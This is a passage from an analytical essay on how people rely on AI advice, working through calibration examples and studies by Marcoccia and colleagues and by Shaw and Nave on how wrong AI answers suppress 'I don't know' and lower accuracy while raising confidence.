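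Suppose a user is right on 70% of questions, regardless of how sure the machine is. They accept every machine answer with more than 70% stated confidence and otherwise give their own. This rule is sensible if the machine is calibrated. In the following invented example, two machines give the same 100 answers but state different confidence levels.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Calibrated machine states | Overconfident machine states |
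|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 97% |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 85% |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% | 55% |

With the calibrated machine, the user accepts only the first 40 answers. With the overconfident one, the user also accepts the second 40.

| | Calibrated machine | Overconfident machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine answers accepted | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong machine answers accepted | 4 | 20 |
| User's own wrong answers | 18 | 6 |
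| Total errors | 22 | 26 |

The user would make 30 errors alone and 34 by always copying either machine. Compared with working alone, the user makes eight fewer errors with the calibrated machine and four fewer with the overconfident one. Correcting the overconfident machine's confidence scores would prevent four more errors without changing any of its answers.

A user who has learned how the overconfident machine behaves could get the same benefit by accepting only answers above 90%. The participants in the betting game learned to interpret inaccurate scores this way, but they got feedback after every question. Calibration is most useful to people who have little experience with a machine or who seldom find out whether it was right.

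The result in this example also depends on how well the user does on the questions that are hard for the machine. If the user is right on only 55% of the second 40 questions, accepting the machine's answers there prevents two errors, and the overconfident machine becomes the more helpful one. The 70% rule is then too strict, and the machine's exaggerated confidence happens to compensate for that. Fregosi and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that making an AI seem more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's decisions. This works only when people are too cautious, and it would backfire with users who already accept too many of the AI's answers.

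Even if the machine's confidence is well calibrated, the user cannot use it to pick out the four wrong answers among the 40 given with 90% confidence. All 40 have the same score, so any rule based on confidence alone treats them the same way. The user also still rejects 30 right answers because the machine gave them with low confidence.

Avoiding these errors requires better discrimination. Both machines in the example rank their answers in the same order, so they have the same AUC, about 0.77. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that language models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It estimates that a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

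If the machine in the example could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the user would accept all 66 right answers and answer the other 34 questions alone, making about ten errors. Better calibration reduces the number of errors from 26 to 22, and perfect discrimination would remove another 12.

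## What happens when the machine is wrong and "I don't know" is allowed

In the examples so far, the person always gives an answer. Tournament teams had no reason to leave a bonus part blank, since a wrong answer and a blank both scored zero. In most other settings a wrong answer is worse than none, and a person who doesn't know can say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how often people still admit they don't know when an AI offers them an answer.

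In five online experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films. One asked for the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another for Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. Their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. For example, it answered that Asenath's pet was a monkey, a falcon or a dove, when it is a cat. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered correctly, but they too failed to name the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

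Participants could decline to answer by leaving a question blank or writing "I don't know". The researchers also counted random typing as declining, but treated a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer.

### Five experiments with wrong advice

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions either alone or with the option of asking the AI. Those working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b, with 310 new people, used answers saved from Study 1a. People declined 44% of the time without the AI and 3% with it.

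The other three studies added money. Half of the groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Study 2 explained this rule once and asked people after every question how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Study 3 repeated the rule at every question and stopped asking about confidence, in case that question had encouraged people to guess. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

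Each cell in the table gives the percentage without the AI, then with it. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages for the other two outcomes.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 | 55 → 89 |
| Study 2, money | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 | 46 → 81 |
| Study 3, no money | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 | 40 → 88 |
| Study 3, money | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 | 32 → 76 |
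| Study 4, no money | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 | 38 → 92 |
| Study 4, money | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 | 34 → 79 |

In Study 2, people without the AI or money had an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so on average their confidence was close to their accuracy. With the AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. Money narrowed this gap only slightly, with confidence at 73.5 and accuracy at 17%.

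Money did make people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4 when nothing was at stake, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. They were also right more often. In Studies 3 and 4, money did not improve the accuracy of people working alone, so the gain probably came from ignoring the AI more often. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its figures are clear.)

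Even so, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The payment rule works like AA-Omniscience's scoring, so answering pays only when a person is more than 50% sure. People working alone also answered a little too readily. Between 42% and 45% of the answers they gave for money were right, and they lost about a cent or less per question.

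### The prediction that failed

Before collecting data for Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that access to the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies supported the prediction. The researchers conclude that the AI and the money had largely independent effects.

That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In Study 3, money raised how often people declined to answer by similar amounts, 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it. In relative terms, the rate rose by about a quarter without the AI (from 32% to 41%) and more than quadrupled with it (from 2% to 8%). Measured that way, the AI strengthened the effect of money, the opposite of the prediction.

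### What the design isolates

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so access to the AI caused the differences. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the fall in accuracy means people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. In Study 2 without money, accuracy fell by about 18 points from 28%, so people with the AI lost at least 64% of the right answers they would have given without it. The true share is higher if they also got some right answers from the AI. They may have, because two of its 18 saved answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, match answers the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied every AI answer would have been right about 11% of the time, which is close to the accuracy observed.

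The drop in "I don't know" may have been sensible delegation to a tool that participants expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the tool was unreliable, but participants never learned which answers were right, and a person who has usually found chatbots accurate could reasonably expect the same here.

The researchers also suggest that having an answer available lowers the level of confidence people need before they will respond. But that threshold may have stayed the same while the AI's answer raised people's confidence above it. The jump in confidence from 30 to 76 could by itself explain why hardly anyone declined. Comparing how often people with and without the AI declined at the same level of confidence would help separate the two explanations. This matters because if the threshold has not moved, telling people how unreliable the AI is should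 be enough to get them to say "I don't know" again.

Some people who declined may also have been saving effort rather than judging their own knowledge. The base payment was only £0.30, and copying an AI's answer takes little more work than leaving a blank.

The experiments also don't show that the effect is specific to AI, since no group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website. Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to outsource the judgment altogether. But people can move partway only when the answer is something like a number, not when they are choosing between a cat and a falcon.

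IBM Think adds that the paper has not been peer reviewed and did not test safeguards such as uncertainty labels or links to sources. The paper also did not test an AI that sometimes declines to answer, as some newer models do.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied an AI that was right about half the time. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their three experiments gave a total of 1,372 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. A similar, invented puzzle is "A pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much is the pen?" The tempting answer is 20 cents, but the right answer is 10 cents.

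In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and explain it briefly. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Accuracy |
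|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when it was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong. A fast and accurate chatbot can make up for a lack of time, but people who rely on a wrong one do worse than people working alone.

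In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it.

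People were more accurate with money and feedback, but access to a wrong chatbot still lowered their accuracy by about the same proportion. In the control group, people were right 42.4% of the time without the chatbot and 30.7% when it was wrong, a relative drop of 28%. With money and feedback, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a relative drop of 29%. This comparison is rough because the figures without the chatbot come from only one puzzle per person.

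The term "surrender" is also too strong for the data. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give to the puzzle anyway. Someone who worked through the puzzle, reached 20 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as surrendering, even though the advice had changed nothing. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it comes from comparing people with and without the chatbot.

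Neither paper seems to have an independent replication yet. Each repeated its main result in its own experiments, and both support the central point that a wrong answer from an AI lowers accuracy while raising confidence. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer.

### How accurate the machine has to be

A machine that is wrong on half of the questions can still help. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average accuracy with the chatbot was about 51%, compared with 46% without it. If the chatbot is right with probability m, and people behave as they did in that experiment, access to it raises accuracy when

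0.710m + 0.315(1 − m) > 0.458,

which is true when m is above about 36%.

Marcoccia and colleagues had no condition in which the AI was often right, so the same calculation for the film questions needs an assumption. Suppose people follow correct advice 90% of the time, a little less than the 92.7% in the puzzle experiment, and otherwise score 10%, as they did in Study 2 without money. Their accuracy is then

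0.90m + 0.10(1 − m) = 0.10 + 0.80m.

When m is above 22.5%, this exceeds the 28% that people achieved alone. If people followed only 70% of correct advice, the break-even point would be 30%. It would instead be about 31% if the 10% came entirely from copying the two saved answers that happened to be acceptable, because people would then have got almost nothing right when the AI was wrong. The calculation also assumes that people working alone would still score 28% on questions the AI can answer, which may be easier for people too.

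People can get more answers right without making fewer mistakes. The next table shows the formula's results for 100 questions, on the assumption that people with the AI still decline to answer only one.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 17 | 55 |
| AI right on 30% | 34 | 1 | 65 |
| AI right on 50% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| AI right on 80% | 74 | 1 | 25 |

With an AI that is right on 30% of questions, people give six more right answers and ten more wrong ones, because they answer 16 questions they would otherwise have declined. The AI reduces wrong answers only when it is right on more than about 43% of questions. Whether it is worth having therefore depends partly on the penalty for a mistake. For the people in Study 2 who lost 10 cents for each wrong answer, the AI would have had to be right on about 35% of questions to increase their earnings, compared with 22% to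 increase their accuracy.

An AI that reduces the number of mistakes can still increase the number made with confidence. In the third puzzle experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. If the same holds for the film questions, people using an AI that is right half the time would give 49 wrong answers with an average confidence of about 76%. Without it, they would give 55 wrong answers with an average confidence of about 30%. People who are 76% sure may act on a wrong answer that they might have looked up or described as a guess if they were 30% sure. With an AI that is right on 80% of questions, an average confidence of 76% would roughly match people's accuracy, but it would not help them find the 25 wrong answers.

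### Why tournament players resisted

The tournament teams gave up a right answer in about 4% of the cases where a machine was wrong, and in 12.9% of the cases where neither machine supported them. People answering the film questions lost at least 64% of their right answers when nothing was at stake. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the film experiments never recorded a first answer, and some people may have stopped trying to remember the film once they read the AI's answer.

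Penalties for wrong answers cannot explain the gap. Bonus questions had no penalty, while the film participants who lost money for wrong answers still gave up at least 41% to 48% of their right ones. But the tournament players were trying to win a game, which may have motivated them more than 10 cents would.

Having two machines explains some of the difference. When a machine supported a team's right answer, the team gave it up only 0.5% of the time. Without any such support, teams gave up a right answer 12.9% of the time, which is still far below 64%.

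The choice of film questions explains why the AI did so much harm overall, but not directly why people believed it, since both the 12.9% and the 64% concern wrong advice. It may have contributed indirectly by leaving people nothing to check. The clues in a bonus question can rule out a wrong answer, but nothing in a question about a uniform rules out yellow. People can check a reasoning puzzle with arithmetic, and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a wrong chatbot reduced people's right answers by only 31%. However, they consulted it on about half of the puzzles, compared with about 90% of the film questions in Study 2, which could explain most of that difference.

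Tournament teams also had to commit to an answer before they saw the machines' suggestions. So did the participants in the hotel-review study and in Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles. They still gave up a right answer about 28% of the time and, when the AI sounded highly confident, about 32%. Committing first may help, but these participants still gave up right answers more often than the tournament teams did.

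Expertise is the most promising explanation, mainly because it gives people answers they have good reason to be sure of. The tournament teams were confident in nearly all of their right first guesses. People answering the film questions alone had an average confidence of about 30, so many of their right answers must have been little more than hunches, and giving up a hunch for a machine's answer is often sensible. Tournament teams were right but unsure, with no machine agreeing with them, in only six cases. They gave up their answer in three of those, a rate much closer to that of the film experiments.

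The evidence on ability is less direct. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, wrong advice did less harm to people who scored higher on a short reasoning test or enjoyed effortful thinking, and more harm to people who trusted AI more. But reasoning ability is not the same as knowing the subject, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not report whether participants had seen the films.

The tournament players had two further advantages. They heard the correct answers throughout the game, and the organisers had warned them that the questions were meant to stump computers. The film participants had neither feedback nor a warning. No single experiment has varied all these conditions, so how much each contributed is unknown. Researchers could start by giving experienced players and novices the same questions and the same machine's answers, and having a random half of each group answer before seeing the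 machine's answer.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Requiring people to answer first is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply showing an explanation of the AI's recommendation. They mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, and Shaw and Nave found that these people were already less vulnerable to wrong advice. *To Trust or to Think* also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it, so users may not choose the design that helps them most. Its main result covers forcing functions as a group, so it does not show how much answering first contributes.

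Later work has also tried prompting people after they see the AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people rated how ready an AI-written plan was, used a prompt called "Assumptions" or "WhatIf", and then rated the plan again. Such a prompt may expose a weakness in the plan, but it comes too late to show what the person would have thought without the AI.

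Answering first can also do harm, because people may stick to a wrong answer. Participants in the hotel-review study usually kept their wrong answers even when the machine was right. Whether this safeguard helps overall depends on how often only the player is right and how often only the machine is. In the earlier example, the player is right on 60% of questions and the machine on 75%. Out of 100 questions, only the player is right on 15 and only the machine on 30. The rates below are invented.

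| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 60% | 10% | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Answer first, player fairly open to advice | 30% | 20% | 4.5 + 6 = 10.5 |
| Answer first, player stubborn | 30% | 30% | 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 |

With an AI this good, halving over-reliance is not worth a 20-point rise in under-reliance. But on the film questions the AI was almost never right, so people had hardly any good advice to reject. Reducing the loss of right answers from 64% to 30% on those questions would save between nine and ten answers in 100.

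A person's first answer can also be "I don't know". They then have no answer to defend and only need to decide whether the machine is likely enough to be right. When tournament teams had no confident answer of their own and took a machine's, it was right 73.4% of the time. Under the film experiments' payment rule, that would have earned them an average of 4.7 cents per question. The film participants lost money by doing much the same thing. They got no feedback, so they could not tell that their machine was much less accurate than the ones the tournament teams used.
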